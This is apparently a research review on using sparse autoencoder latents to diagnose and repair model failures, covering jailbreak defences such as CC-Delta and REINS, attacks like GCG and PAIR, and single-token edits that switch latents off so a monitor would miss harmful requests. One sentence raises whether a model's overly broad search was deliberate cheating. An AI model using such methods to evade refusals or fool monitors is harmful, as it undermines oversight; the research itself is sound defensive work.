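The researchers did not compare the autoencoder with an uninterpretable bottleneck, such as a projection onto a fixed set of directions with the same reconstruction error, so they have not shown that the sparse latents matter. They mention an earlier defence that cut GCG's success rate on another model, Vicuna, from 94% to 0% by adding random noise to the vectors representing the input tokens. The models and settings differ, but the result shows that a defence can stop GCG without using interpretable latents.

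Saiyed and colleagues also looked for a shared pattern in the latents that attacks activate. They compared sets of the most active latents, scoring overlap on a scale where 1 means identical sets. An attack suffix and random text overlapped by only 0.09, so attacks do activate different latents from random text. But two attack suffixes had an average overlap of 0.36, hardly more than the 0.33 for two random texts.

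### Steering selected latents

A more targeted repair changes only the latents that a diagnosis has linked to jailbreaks. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* introduced one such method, CC-Delta. It compares latents on the words of a harmful request when the request stands alone and when the same words appear inside a jailbreak. Using the same words keeps the rest of the jailbreak, such as a role-playing story, from dominating the comparison. For each latent, the method calculates

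Δᵢ = (mean of zᵢ on the request alone) − (mean of zᵢ on the same words inside the jailbreak)

It keeps latents that shift consistently in one direction, ranks them by the size of that shift relative to its variation, and steers with the top ones:

h_new = h + α Σ Δᵢ dᵢ, summing over the selected latents

The sum is the same for every input, so the repair just adds one fixed vector to the activation. Dense steering also adds a fixed vector, but calculates it from raw activations. The autoencoder only helps choose the direction, and the model can run without it afterwards. The repair also keeps the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, so any benefit can't come from replacing the activation with an imperfect copy.

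The researchers selected latents using 2,020 pairs of prompts from five kinds of jailbreak, then tested the method on twelve kinds. They also tested it against PAIR, the automated rewording attack that Swain and Dutta used. Their safety score is 100% if no reply is harmful. For the table, they chose the strongest steering that lowered scores for knowledge, instruction following and fluency by no more than 10 percentage points each.

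| Chat model | Twelve jailbreaks: no defence, dense, latents (%) | PAIR: no defence, dense, latents (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53.9, 60.4, 63.3 | 22.0, 24.4, 29.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.2, 70.1, 70.5 | 19.4, 21.8, 25.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5, 67.4, 74.1 | 17.3, 18.3, 32.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53.3, 57.3, 70.4 | 17.3, 21.1, 36.4 |

Latent steering did better than dense steering in every comparison, although the difference was negligible for Gemma 2 9B on the twelve jailbreaks. The gains against PAIR were modest at this limit. With a limit of 25 points, latent steering raised the safety score under PAIR to between 63% and 68% in three models and to 34% in Gemma 2 9B. PAIR does not use gradients or knowledge of the steered latents, so these results don't show how well the defence would work against an attacker who targets it directly.

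Two other defences were competitive with latent steering. Adversarial training on Qwen2.5's internal activations reached a safety score of 79.5% on the twelve jailbreaks with a smaller loss of utility than latent steering, though it used about twice as much training data. Screening prompts with OpenAI's moderation service gave scores of 79–84% on the same jailbreaks, higher than latent steering at the 10-point limit. That comparison somewhat favours the filter, because its utility scores don't count any harmless prompts it blocks.

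The best evidence that the sparse latents helped comes from an experiment on Llama 3.1 8B that removed parts of the selection method. With either the word matching or the statistical filter removed, improving safety reduced utility more, and with both removed, utility collapsed. Adding word matching to dense steering made it ineffective. The autoencoder therefore seems to have made a useful selection possible, at least in this model. None of these tests replaced the autoencoder with a dictionary of random directions, which would have shown how much the autoencoder's training contributed.

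This still doesn't show that the latents' labels explain jailbreaks. The top 25 latents in Llama 3.1 8B all activated more weakly inside the jailbreak. The highest-ranked one responds to text about freedom of speech and assembly, which sounds relevant, but others are labelled for music artists, healthy drinks and Java classes. The researchers chose not to use labels to select latents, and they found it hard to interpret individual latents as explanations of the model's behaviour.

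They also tested 13 autoencoders on Gemma 2 and found that neither L0 nor reconstruction error reliably predicted how well steering worked. But Saiyed and colleagues found a clear relation to L0 when they replaced activations with autoencoder reconstructions. One plausible reason for the difference is that CC-Delta adds the reconstruction error back. If so, much of the protection in Saiyed and colleagues' experiment may have come from what the autoencoder lost rather than from the latents it kept.

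### Refusals and broken answers

At its strongest setting, CC-Delta raised Llama 3.1 8B's safety score to 99.3% but reduced its fluency from 99.8% to zero, so the safety score alone would overstate how well the repair worked.

Ding, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *REINS*, counted refusals separately from broken output when they tested 900 harmful requests disguised as ordinary tasks on Qwen3.5-4B-Base. CorrSteer, an earlier method that steers with latents, reduced harmful replies from 90.3% to 43.7%, but 20.3% of its replies were broken text and only 23.7% were refusals.

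REINS uses attribution to find the latents that support the opening of the model's own harmful reply and sets them to zero, while also amplifying latents that are active when the model writes refusals. Harmful replies fell to 26.3%, refusals rose from 3.7% to 63.7%, and only 2.7% of replies were broken. Suppression alone often produced harmless replies that were not refusals, while amplification alone left many harmful replies.

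REINS lowered the model's score on a difficult knowledge test from 50.0% to 45.4%. Ding and colleagues avoided nearly all of this loss by applying REINS only when the latents active on a prompt suggested that the prompt was harmful.

Changing random latents left harmful replies at 90.4%, but this is only limited evidence that the choice of latents matters, because the random change disturbed the model much less than REINS did. It scored 1.0% on a measure of unintended changes to other outputs, compared with 26.4% for REINS. A fairer control would disturb the model equally. Ding and colleagues' main comparison also includes only methods based on latents, so it doesn't show whether REINS beats dense steering. And because they used a base model that rarely refused anything, REINS mostly added a new behaviour instead of repairing one that jailbreaks had disabled.

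Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*, show that changing the baseline can reverse the result of such comparisons. They tested how efficiently different interventions remove refusal from chat models. In Gemma 2 9B, ablating latents in one layer seemed more efficient than dense steering across all layers, but dense steering was more efficient when they applied it at the same layer and with the same size of change. With the largest change, dense steering produced coherent harmful replies 49.6% of the time, compared with 20.9% for the latents.

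The CC-Delta study also used the same layer for both methods but found an advantage for latents. The selection methods may explain the difference, since Luo and colleagues chose latents whose directions were close to the dense refusal direction. Removing refusal is also a different task from restoring it, although Luo and colleagues report that dense steering also preserved capability better when they added refusal. The advantage of sparse latents seems to depend on the model and the selection method.

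Luo and colleagues also found that a routine check can miss the damage from ablation. Ablating 1,600 random latents in Gemma 2 9B lowered its score on a general knowledge test only from 69.2% to 68.1%, but lowered its score on school mathematics problems from 70.0% to 38.3%. Automated judges can also be misleading. After a large ablation in Gemma 2 2B, one judge counted 47.7% of replies as successful jailbreaks, while another, which checked whether the reply fulfilled the request, counted 0.8%.

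### Limiting what fine-tuning changes

In image models, researchers have used latents to prevent a fault instead of repairing it afterwards. Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet makes it much better at classifying ImageNet photographs but can make it worse on other kinds of images, such as sketches. Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, try to prevent this with a method called SAE-FT. They first train an autoencoder on the original CLIP. During fine-tuning, they add a penalty to the usual classification loss:

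penalty = a‖(h − h₀) − W_dec(z − z₀)‖² + (b/p) Σ |zₖ|, summing over latents that were inactive in the original model

Here h₀ and z₀ are the original model's activation and latents for an image, h and z are those of the model being fine-tuned, p is the number of latents, and a and b set the strength of each term. The a term discourages changes that the autoencoder's directions can't express, and the b term discourages activating new latents. Because the autoencoder always keeps 16 latents active, the model has to adapt mainly by changing the strengths of the latents it already used.

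For example, the original CLIP classified a pirate ship as a schooner, and its schooner latent was stronger than its pirate ship latent. After SAE-FT, the pirate ship latent was stronger and the model gave the right answer, though the schooner latent was still active at a weaker level.

Morelli and colleagues also compared SAE-FT with penalties that don't use an autoencoder, a control missing from the insertion experiment. An L2 penalty limits the overall change in the activation. A PCA penalty limits changes to the directions in which the original activations vary most, which aren't necessarily interpretable.

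| Method | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Average accuracy on four shifted datasets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 68.3 | 59.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.3 | 59.1 |
| L2 penalty | 82.8 | 64.5 |
| PCA penalty | 82.6 | 64.5 |
| SAE-FT | 82.9 | 64.6 |

Almost all the improvement over ordinary fine-tuning came from keeping the model close to the original, and the interpretable latents added at most 0.1 points. Morelli and colleagues acknowledge that this gain is marginal and argue that the main benefit is showing more clearly what fine-tuning changed. The latents may help more when the original model is poor at the task. On photographs of wild animals from new locations, SAE-FT scored 38.1 and the L2 penalty scored 34.7, although SAE-FT's score varied by about 1.6 points between runs.

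SAE-FT is also sensitive to the autoencoder's settings. Doubling the number of active latents to 32 reduced the average on the shifted datasets to about 60.7%, and doubling the dictionary size reduced it to about 62.4%. Morelli and colleagues did not retune the penalty for these versions, so the true differences may be smaller.

These experiments measure robustness to distribution shift, meaning a change in the kind of images a model receives, rather than robustness to an attacker. ImageNet-A, one of the four datasets, contains natural photographs that are hard to classify, not images altered by an attacker, although its full name includes the word "adversarial". A model can become more accurate on such photographs and still fail under PGD. Stevinson and colleagues' classifiers, for example, differed widely in accuracy on blurred and noisy images but were all easy to attack.

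Morelli and colleagues did not test SAE-FT against adversarial attacks. It might not help, because it keeps the model's activations close to those of the original CLIP, which small perturbations can fool. Joseph and colleagues achieved a state-of-the-art defence against typographic attacks by steering CLIP's latents, but those attacks use visible writing rather than small perturbations.

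## What must be checked before a latent counts as a diagnosis?

A repair can work even if its diagnosis is wrong, so researchers need other evidence that a latent explains a failure. Even a latent that ranks first, has a fitting label and is active on most of the failures may have no effect on the output. The cause may lie in the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. The latent may also be off on many inputs that fit its label, or appear in only one of several equally good autoencoders. A dictionary of random directions might have produced an equally convincing candidate.

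### The cause may lie in the reconstruction error

Ignoring the reconstruction error, e = h − h′, could harm a diagnosis because part of the error is systematic. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) used a linear map to predict e from h in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. The map explained between 15% and 72% of the error's variance, depending on the autoencoder, whereas pure noise would be unpredictable. Shrinkage accounts for only part of this. The reconstructions were about 10% shorter than the original activations, but the predicted error had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with h, and simple shrinkage would give a value near 1. Engels and colleagues infer that the autoencoders mostly fail to learn certain regions of activation space.

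A larger dictionary may not help. Small and large autoencoders mostly reconstructed the same tokens badly. In the middle layers, as the dictionary grew at a fixed L0, the part of h that neither the copy nor the linear map could explain stayed about the same size. Adding either this part of the error or the part the linear map could explain back to the copy improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to the size of the part added.

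An autoencoder can explain less variance yet better preserve the model's predictions. *ReSAE* (2026) describes autoencoders that did so, compared with standard ones, when their reconstructions replaced the activations at several layers at once. Even a small reconstruction error may contain the information that matters for a particular failure.

Researchers can check this by testing the failure itself. For a failing input and its matched control, they combine the failing input's copy with the control's error:

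h_test = h′(failing) + e(control)

Suppose m, the log-probability of the wrong answer minus that of the right one, is 3.0 on the failing input and −1.0 on the control. If m is 2.6 with h_test, the latents account for most of the failure. If m is −0.5, the error accounts for most of it, and no latent in this dictionary can explain that part. Running the model on h′ alone is simpler, but the result is harder to interpret because the imperfect copy itself degrades the model's output.

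### The latent may be off on inputs that fit its label

A label describes the passages on which a latent is active. It provides no information about similar passages on which the latent is off.

One cause of such gaps is feature absorption. *A is for Absorption* (2024) studied it using a task with clear answers, identifying a word's first letter. Suppose a layer represents "starts with L" as the direction (1, 0) and "lion" as (0, 1). The word "lamp" then produces the activation (1, 0), and "lion" produces (1, 1) because it also starts with L. An autoencoder could give each feature its own latent, or it could give the lion latent the direction (0.71, 0.71), which already includes "starts with L".

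| Dictionary | Latents active on "lamp" | Latents active on "lion" | L1 norm on "lion" | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate directions | L at 1 | L at 1, lion at 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Lion latent includes L | L at 1 | lion at 1.41 | 1.41 | 0 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct both words perfectly, but training favours the one with the combined direction because it needs only one active latent for "lion" and has a lower penalty. The encoder can keep the L latent inactive for "lion" by using the weights (1, −1), which give 1 for "lamp" and 0 for "lion".

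A researcher who inspected the L latent would see it activate on "lamp", "lake" and "lemon" and have no reason to suspect a gap. Ablating it would not remove the first-letter information from "lion", because the lion latent carries that information. *A is for Absorption* describes a real case in which the first-letter latent was unexpectedly off and the absorbing latent had the causal effect. Likewise, a latent for harmful requests could be off on requests about weapons if a weapons latent had absorbed the general harm signal.

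A related problem is feature splitting, in which several narrow latents replace a broad one. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of encoding data as text, that split into three in a larger dictionary. One of the three responded to letters, one to digits and one to strings that encoded ordinary text. If a failure depends on a split feature, each narrow latent will track only some of the failures and may rank low.

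*Tree SAE* (2026) sets out the standard measurements for both problems. Researchers train a linear classifier to find the direction for a word's first letter, select the latents that best predict that letter, and count the words on which those latents fail to detect it. They count a letter as split if adding another latent raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. *A is for Absorption* tested autoencoders from Gemma Scope, an earlier version of Google's collection, and none matched the linear classifier at this task. Tuning the autoencoders' settings could reduce absorption but not eliminate it.

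Most latents can't be checked against a known answer, such as the first letter of a word. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, therefore showed a language model 15 passages that activate a latent and asked it to write ten more of the same kind. A latent's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it. In an autoencoder with a million latents for Gemma 2 2B, of 1,347 latents with very good interpretability scores, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less.

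Poor writing by the language model doesn't explain these results. People who didn't know which passages had failed judged 79% of the failed ones indistinguishable from the latent's examples, compared with 83% of the passages that did activate the latent. Chance may explain some of the 82, because a latent that responds to 80% of suitable passages would score 0.5 or less on ten passages about 3% of the time, but it can't plausibly explain the 23. The true share of insensitive latents may be higher, since Tian and colleagues excluded 79% of the latents they sampled, mostly because they activated too rarely or needed longer passages.

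Low sensitivity weakens any conclusion based on a latent being off. When Claude Mythos Preview wrote a search that was too broad, no worrying latents were active, which suggested an accident. The strength of that inference depends on how reliably those latents activate during deliberate cheating of this kind.

TopK autoencoders have the additional problem that a latent can switch off when its own score hasn't changed. Suppose k = 2 and three latents have scores of 3.00, 1.02 and 1.00. If rewording the sentence raises the lowest score to 1.03, the latent with 1.02 drops out. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often paraphrasing a text causes this in autoencoders trained on GPT-2, with particular attention to rare latents, defined as those active on 0.5–5% of tokens.

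| k | Rare latents still active after paraphrase (%) | Inputs with a near-tie at the cutoff (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 64.5 | 10 |
| 64 | 59.1 | 27 |
| 128 | 49.7 | 54 |

Reconstruction improved over the same range, so choosing k by reconstruction alone would make the rare latents less reliable. Latents closest to the cutoff dropped out 94% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those furthest above it. Changing the training objective to preserve the order of latents near the cutoff raised the sensitivity of rare latents by 8.8 percentage points on new texts. Some of the switching off may be harmless, because a latent for a particular word should switch off when a paraphrase removes that word.

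Huang and colleagues found that dictionary size made little difference, but Tian and colleagues found that average sensitivity was lower in wider dictionaries and rose slightly with L0. The autoencoders' designs may explain the disagreement. Tian and colleagues' largest test used JumpReLU autoencoders, which don't fix how many latents can be active at once.

To check a latent before using it as a diagnosis, researchers can write or collect new inputs that fit its label, vary their wording and subject, and count how many activate the latent. They can compare the result with that of a linear probe trained on the same property.

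### The latent may exist in only one autoencoder

Training starts from random weights, and a different start can lead to a different dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random seed. They paired the latents of two autoencoders to maximize the average cosine similarity, once between encoder directions and once between decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

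By this rule, two autoencoders with about 33,000 latents each for Pythia-160M shared 42% of them, and two with 131,000 each for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Among nine Pythia autoencoders, about 35% of the latents in each had no counterpart in any of the others. Longer training increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries and a larger number of active latents reduced it. Autoencoders trained with an L1 penalty shared more latents than TopK ones.

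Interpretable latents can be unstable too. One latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1 for accuracy, but its similarity to its partner in the other autoencoder was 0.10.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and found more agreement. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Most latents reappeared nearly every time, and a smaller group almost never did. Agreement was probably higher because the dictionaries were smaller, with about 16,000 latents, and the matching rule compared only decoder directions. The unstable latents responded more often to fragments of words and had much less effect on GPT-2's predictions. A latent with a large causal effect is therefore less likely to be unstable, which is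 reassuring for diagnosis.

Unstable latents can still represent something real. Gerasimov and colleagues found that these latents rarely reappeared individually, but as a group they covered much the same region of activation space in every run. For example, one run might learn three latents with directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), while another learns (⅔, ⅔, −⅓), (⅔, −⅓, ⅔) and (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔). Both sets span the same three-dimensional space, but no direction in one has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any direction in the other, so all six would count as unstable at a threshold of 0.7. If a failure depends on such a region, researchers should test the latents as a group instead of attributing the failure to one of them.

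Dictionary size also changes what each latent represents. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* compared dictionaries for GPT-2 by moving latents from a larger one into a smaller one. If adding a latent improved the reconstruction, the smaller dictionary had been missing that information. For example, a dictionary with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure" that resembled nothing in a dictionary with 768.

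Larger dictionaries can also combine features that are better kept apart. If a layer represents three colours and three shapes, a small dictionary might have six latents and use two of them for a blue square. A larger one might have nine latents, one for every combination, and use only one for the blue square, which is sparser. To find such combinations, the researchers trained a second autoencoder on the latents' directions. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. A latent labelled "Einstein" could therefore affect a model's answer through its "famous person" part, which the label would not show. The researchers recommend trying several dictionary sizes for a given task.

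The amount of training data matters more for individual latents than for reconstruction. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders trained on small samples with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one TopK variant on Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of the latents strictly matched the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million, although reconstruction was close to the reference at the smaller sample sizes. Weakly matched latents could have quite different labels, as when a latent for medical topics was paired with one for mathematical expressions and code.

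The kind of data also matters. Ghosh and colleagues found that choosing varied activations usually produced latents that were easier to describe but made reconstruction worse. According to *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), autoencoders trained on general text often lack latents for specialised tasks, so diagnosing a failure in medical or legal work may require an autoencoder trained on text from that field.

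To check stability, researchers can repeat the whole diagnosis, including the ablation, with another seed and another dictionary size. Agreement within the Gemma Scope collection is weaker evidence than it appears, because all the autoencoders in it started from the same seed, as the DeepMind team told Paulo and Belrose. Vetter and colleagues provided stronger evidence by finding persona latents like those in GPT-4o in four other models, each with its own dictionary.

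### Random structure can produce an equally good candidate

A search through a million latents will find some that look meaningful, so researchers need to know what the same search would find if there were nothing to discover. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. They labelled the latents and scored the labels using Paulo and colleagues' automatic method. In many settings, the scores were similar for the trained and random models. The scores fell close to chance only in a control that replaced each token's input with fresh random noise, even when the same word recurred.

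These latents may still have been meaningful. Text is already sparse, because any given word is absent from most passages, and Heap and colleagues suggest that a random network may preserve this structure. An autoencoder could then correctly find a latent for the word "bank" in a network that has learned nothing about banks. The random models' latents tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens at every depth, whereas the trained models' latents responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. Counting the different tokens that activate a latent is therefore a quick test of whether it could just be a word detector.

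In earlier work, Bricken and colleagues found that the scores did separate trained from random single-layer models, and Heap and colleagues also saw a larger gap in their smallest models. Another earlier study found much more meaningful structure in trained chess models than in random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that chess positions may lack the sparse structure already present in language.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and restricted the autoencoder instead. One version had decoder directions fixed at random values. Another could train its decoder directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. A third had a random, fixed encoder, so it could learn only the thresholds and the decoder. The table gives results for Gemma 2 2B. Probing measures how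 well a single latent predicts a labelled property. Causal editing measures whether changing latents alters one fact about an entity, such as which country a city is in, while preserving others.

| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probing accuracy | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
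| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The autoencoder whose directions were kept near their random starting values also scored 0.88 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good scores on these tests don't show that an autoencoder has found meaningful features.

That conclusion is sound, but the paper's claim that the baselines match trained autoencoders is too strong, because it compares the trained autoencoders with whichever baseline did best on each test, and no single baseline does well on all of them. In the paper's significance tests across three layers of two models, the trained autoencoders were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons for probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing.

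The best baseline is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of about 0.6 to a real feature, whereas the figure for a random direction in this layer is typically about 0.02. The baseline's encoder was also free to learn when each latent should be active, which is what the interpretability score measures. However, when Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum similarity from 0.8 to 0.95, which leaves much less room to learn, the causal editing score fell only to 0.68.

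Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much rarer than others, three of the four designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. The test is harsh because random directions overlap much more in 100 dimensions than in the thousands of dimensions of a language model. The result still matters for diagnosis, since the feature behind an unusual failure may well be rare.

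Groups of latents might be meaningful even if single latents are not. Korznikov and colleagues counter that researchers label and steer latents one at a time, and that the trained autoencoders' advantage was only 3–8% when a probe used five latents. They present their results as a criticism of current tests rather than a case against sparse autoencoders.

To check a diagnosis, researchers can repeat the search for failure latents in a dictionary with random directions and run the best candidate through the same tests. If that candidate separates failures from controls and changes the output as well as the trained latent does, the trained latent's success is not evidence that the autoencoder found something the model had learned.

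### The latent may be active without affecting the output

In Guo and colleagues' test on the language spoken in Turkey, ablating the latent that ranked highest by activation barely changed the answer. Ablation rules out latents like this one, which are active but have little effect on the output. If a failure remains after a latent is ablated, the latent's activity wasn't necessary for it, although another latent may have produced the same effect in its place.

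If the failure disappears, matched random controls can rule out that any disturbance of the same size would have worked. The control latents should be active about as often as the candidate on the failing inputs, and removing them should change the activation by a similar amount. Gerasimov and colleagues needed such an adjustment because their unstable latents were active on only 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. They removed four unstable latents for every stable one to compare roughly equal amounts of activity. Otherwise, the unstable latents would have looked unimportant partly because they were rarely active.

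Testing a latent on held-out failures guards against a lucky choice. It also gives a fairer estimate of the latent's effect, which is likely to look too large on the data used to pick it. A candidate that is no better than 99 matched controls has about a 1 in 100 chance of beating them all on new failures. Beating them on the original failures would be much weaker evidence. Taking the new failures from another source, such as a different hospital or attack method, also tests whether the diagnosis applies more widely.

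Testing latents one at a time can mislead researchers about their combined effect. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) tried to predict how steering several latents at once would change a model's answers to a knowledge test. Adding up the latents' individual effects left a residual of 0.64, which fell to 0.39 when the prediction included interactions between pairs. In other tasks, an autoencoder's reconstruction error was almost unrelated to how often such predictions got the direction of the combined effect wrong. Researchers who plan to ablate ten latents therefore need to test all ten together.

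A latent can pass all these tests and still have the wrong label, because none of them uses the label.

### A checklist for one invented diagnosis

Suppose a language model summarises patients' notes and sometimes lists a discontinued drug as current. A research team compares 200 failures from one hospital with 200 similar notes that the model summarised correctly. The highest-ranked latent is labelled "medication lists", and the team suspects that this latent makes the model treat every listed drug as current. The team sets aside 100 failures and 100 correct summaries from a second hospital and works through the checks in order, starting with those that need no new autoencoder.

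| Check | Result | Result that would count against the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Replace the reconstruction error with the matched control's | 164 of 200 failures remain | Most failures disappear |
| 2. Ablate the latent on the original failures | 118 of 200 corrected | Few corrected |
| 3. Ablate it on the second hospital's notes | 41 of 100 failures corrected, 3 of 100 correct summaries spoiled | Few corrected, or many spoiled |
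| 4. Ablate 99 matched latents, one at a time, on the second hospital's failures | The best corrects 9 of 100 | Several correct about 40 |
| 5. Write 100 new notes with medication lists | The latent is active on 62 | It is active on only a few |
| 6. Repeat with two new seeds and a larger dictionary | A single latent or small group corrects 36–40 of 100 each time | Nothing similar appears |
| 7. Repeat the search in a dictionary of random directions | The best latent corrects 12 of 100 | It corrects about 40 |

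The share corrected fell from 59% at the first hospital to 41% at the second. This could be because the search favours candidates that scored well by chance, or because the hospitals differ. The team should report the 41%, with a 95% interval of roughly 32–51%.

In the fifth check, 34 of the 100 new notes mention insulin, but the "medication lists" latent is active on only four of those. A separate insulin latent may be active on the other 30 instead, so the team should test that latent next and narrow the label in the meantime. The team also can't assume a summary is safe just because the "medication lists" latent is inactive.

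The sixth check supports attributing the failures to a small region of activation space, which several autoencoders divide in different ways, rather than to one particular latent. With one new seed, a latent with a similarity of 0.81 to the original corrects 38 failures. With the other, no latent has a similarity above 0.55, but three latents together correct 36. In the larger dictionary, the original latent splits into one for tablets and one for injections, which together correct 40.

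The team can now claim that activity in this region contributes to about two fifths of such errors at a hospital not used in the search. The team has not explained the other errors, and it has tested only ordinary notes, not notes written to manipulate the readings.

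## Do the readings hold up when the input is adversarial?

To diagnose an attack, researchers have to read latents on inputs that an attacker chose, which are the inputs most likely to distort the readings. Suppose a latent for harmful requests is active on a request but switches off when an attacker changes one word. If the model no longer represents the request as harmful, the latent is correct and helps explain how the attack works. But the model may still represent the request as harmful even though the latent is off. The latent would then mislead the researchers, and a monitor that relied on it would miss the request.

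In the second case, the activation changed too little to affect the model's behavior but enough to switch latents on or off. It must have changed at least slightly, because an autoencoder always gives the same latents for the same activation.

### Changing a single token

Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how far an attacker can shift the readings. They start from the idea that texts with similar meanings should have similar latents and texts with unrelated meanings should not. Nobody can measure distance in meaning directly, so they count changed tokens instead. The robustness of the reading on a text x depends on the worst case:

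max over x′ of d(z, z′), where x′ differs from x by at most ε tokens

A smaller maximum means a more robust reading. For whole sets of latents, the distance d is 1 minus the concept overlap ratio:

overlap = (number of latents among the k most active on both texts) / k

If k is 50 and the two lists share 20 latents, the overlap is 40%. In the experiments, ε was a single token. The number of tokens changed is only a rough guide to how much the meaning changes, since adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning and a paraphrase can preserve it while replacing nearly every word.

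Li and colleagues tested Gemma 2 2B and 9B with JumpReLU autoencoders and Llama 3 8B with TopK autoencoders. Their four datasets contrasted harmful with harmless requests, business with sports headlines, positive with negative film reviews, and sentences about art with sentences about science. For each combination of model, autoencoder and dataset, they chose 200 pairs of unrelated texts with an initial overlap below 30% (35% for Gemma 2 2B). They read the latents only at the final position of a short added phrase that leads the model to state what the text is about.

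After an adversarial change to one token, the overlap between a text's latents and those of its original fell to roughly 20–30%, about as low as the overlap between the unrelated texts in each pair. Attacks designed to imitate the unrelated text nearly doubled the overlap with it. These figures are averages over attacks on every token position, so an attacker who could choose the best position would do at least as well.

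Attacks on individual latents also worked for over 60% of those selected, rising to about 90% when the aim was to switch the latent off. They consistently failed only when the aim was to switch on the latents that were least active on the original text, many of which were probably dead. One latent responded to verbs such as "hurled" and "fled", but replacing a different word in the sentence switched it off at "hurled".

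### Did the model's own activations change?

Li and colleagues conclude that the attacks manipulate the latents "without notably affecting the base LLM's activations". Their main evidence comes from linear probes trained on the raw activations, one for each model and dataset, to detect a broad property such as whether a request is harmful. Every probe was at least 90% accurate on the original texts. On 600 altered texts, the share in which the probe missed the property rose by at most 4.5 percentage points, and by at most 2.3 points in eleven of the twelve tests. The models' summaries of the altered texts also rarely reflected the substituted token.

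These results are good evidence that the broad property survived, but they provide little evidence about the rest of the activation. A probe measures one direction, and an activation in Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 entries, so most of it can change without affecting the probe. For example, suppose an activation has three entries and the probe uses only the first. There are also three latents, one for each entry, and each switches on when its entry exceeds 0.5.

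| | Large change | Small change |
|---|---|---|
| Activation before | (2, 2, 0) | (2, 0.55, 0.45) |
| Activation after | (2, 0, 2) | (2, 0.45, 0.55) |
| Probe reading before and after | 2 and 2 | 2 and 2 |
| Active latents before | First and second | First and second |
| Active latents after | First and third | First and third |
| Overlap | 50% | 50% |
| Size of change relative to the activation | 100% | 7% |

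The probe and the overlap give the same results in both columns. But in the first column the latents correctly show a large change, while in the second a small change happens to cross two thresholds. Comparing how far the activation itself moved with how far harmless edits move it would distinguish the two cases.

Other evidence in the paper suggests that the activations did change. Attacks meant to make the latents differ from the original worked better in deeper layers. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because small input changes can have disproportionate effects on a model's activations. They attribute the trends across layers to the models' representations rather than to the autoencoders, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the activations were barely affected. In addition, many of the substituted tokens in their published examples are programming terms or foreign words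 that don't belong in the sentence. A model might well represent such a word even if it leaves it out of a summary, in which case a latent that responded to the word would be correct.

Research on feature attribution, which estimates how much each part of an input contributed to a network's output, has faced the same problem. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, note that many tests alter an image slightly and assume that the network still treats it the same way. In one of their examples, random noise of up to 0.05 per pixel value made a network misclassify about half of the altered images, and noise of up to 0.06 raised that to 85%. A good explanation should change when the network's answer does, so Kiourti and colleagues compare explanations only for inputs that the network puts in the same class with a similar score. A similar test for latents would use only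 altered texts that leave the model's predictions almost unchanged. It would still need to compare activations directly, because different activations can lead to the same prediction.

### Is overlap too strict a measure?

The overlap ratio gives the same weight to losing a barely active latent as the strongest one, so harmless edits can lower it considerably. Li and colleagues asked GPT-4.1-mini for 50 versions of each text with one word replaced by a synonym. The average overlap with the original fell to 66–73%, depending on the model and autoencoder, but none of the individually selected latents switched on or off. The latents selected for switching off were the most active ones, so much of the turnover was probably among weaker latents. This fits Huang and colleagues' finding that paraphrasing mainly switches off latents near the cutoff.

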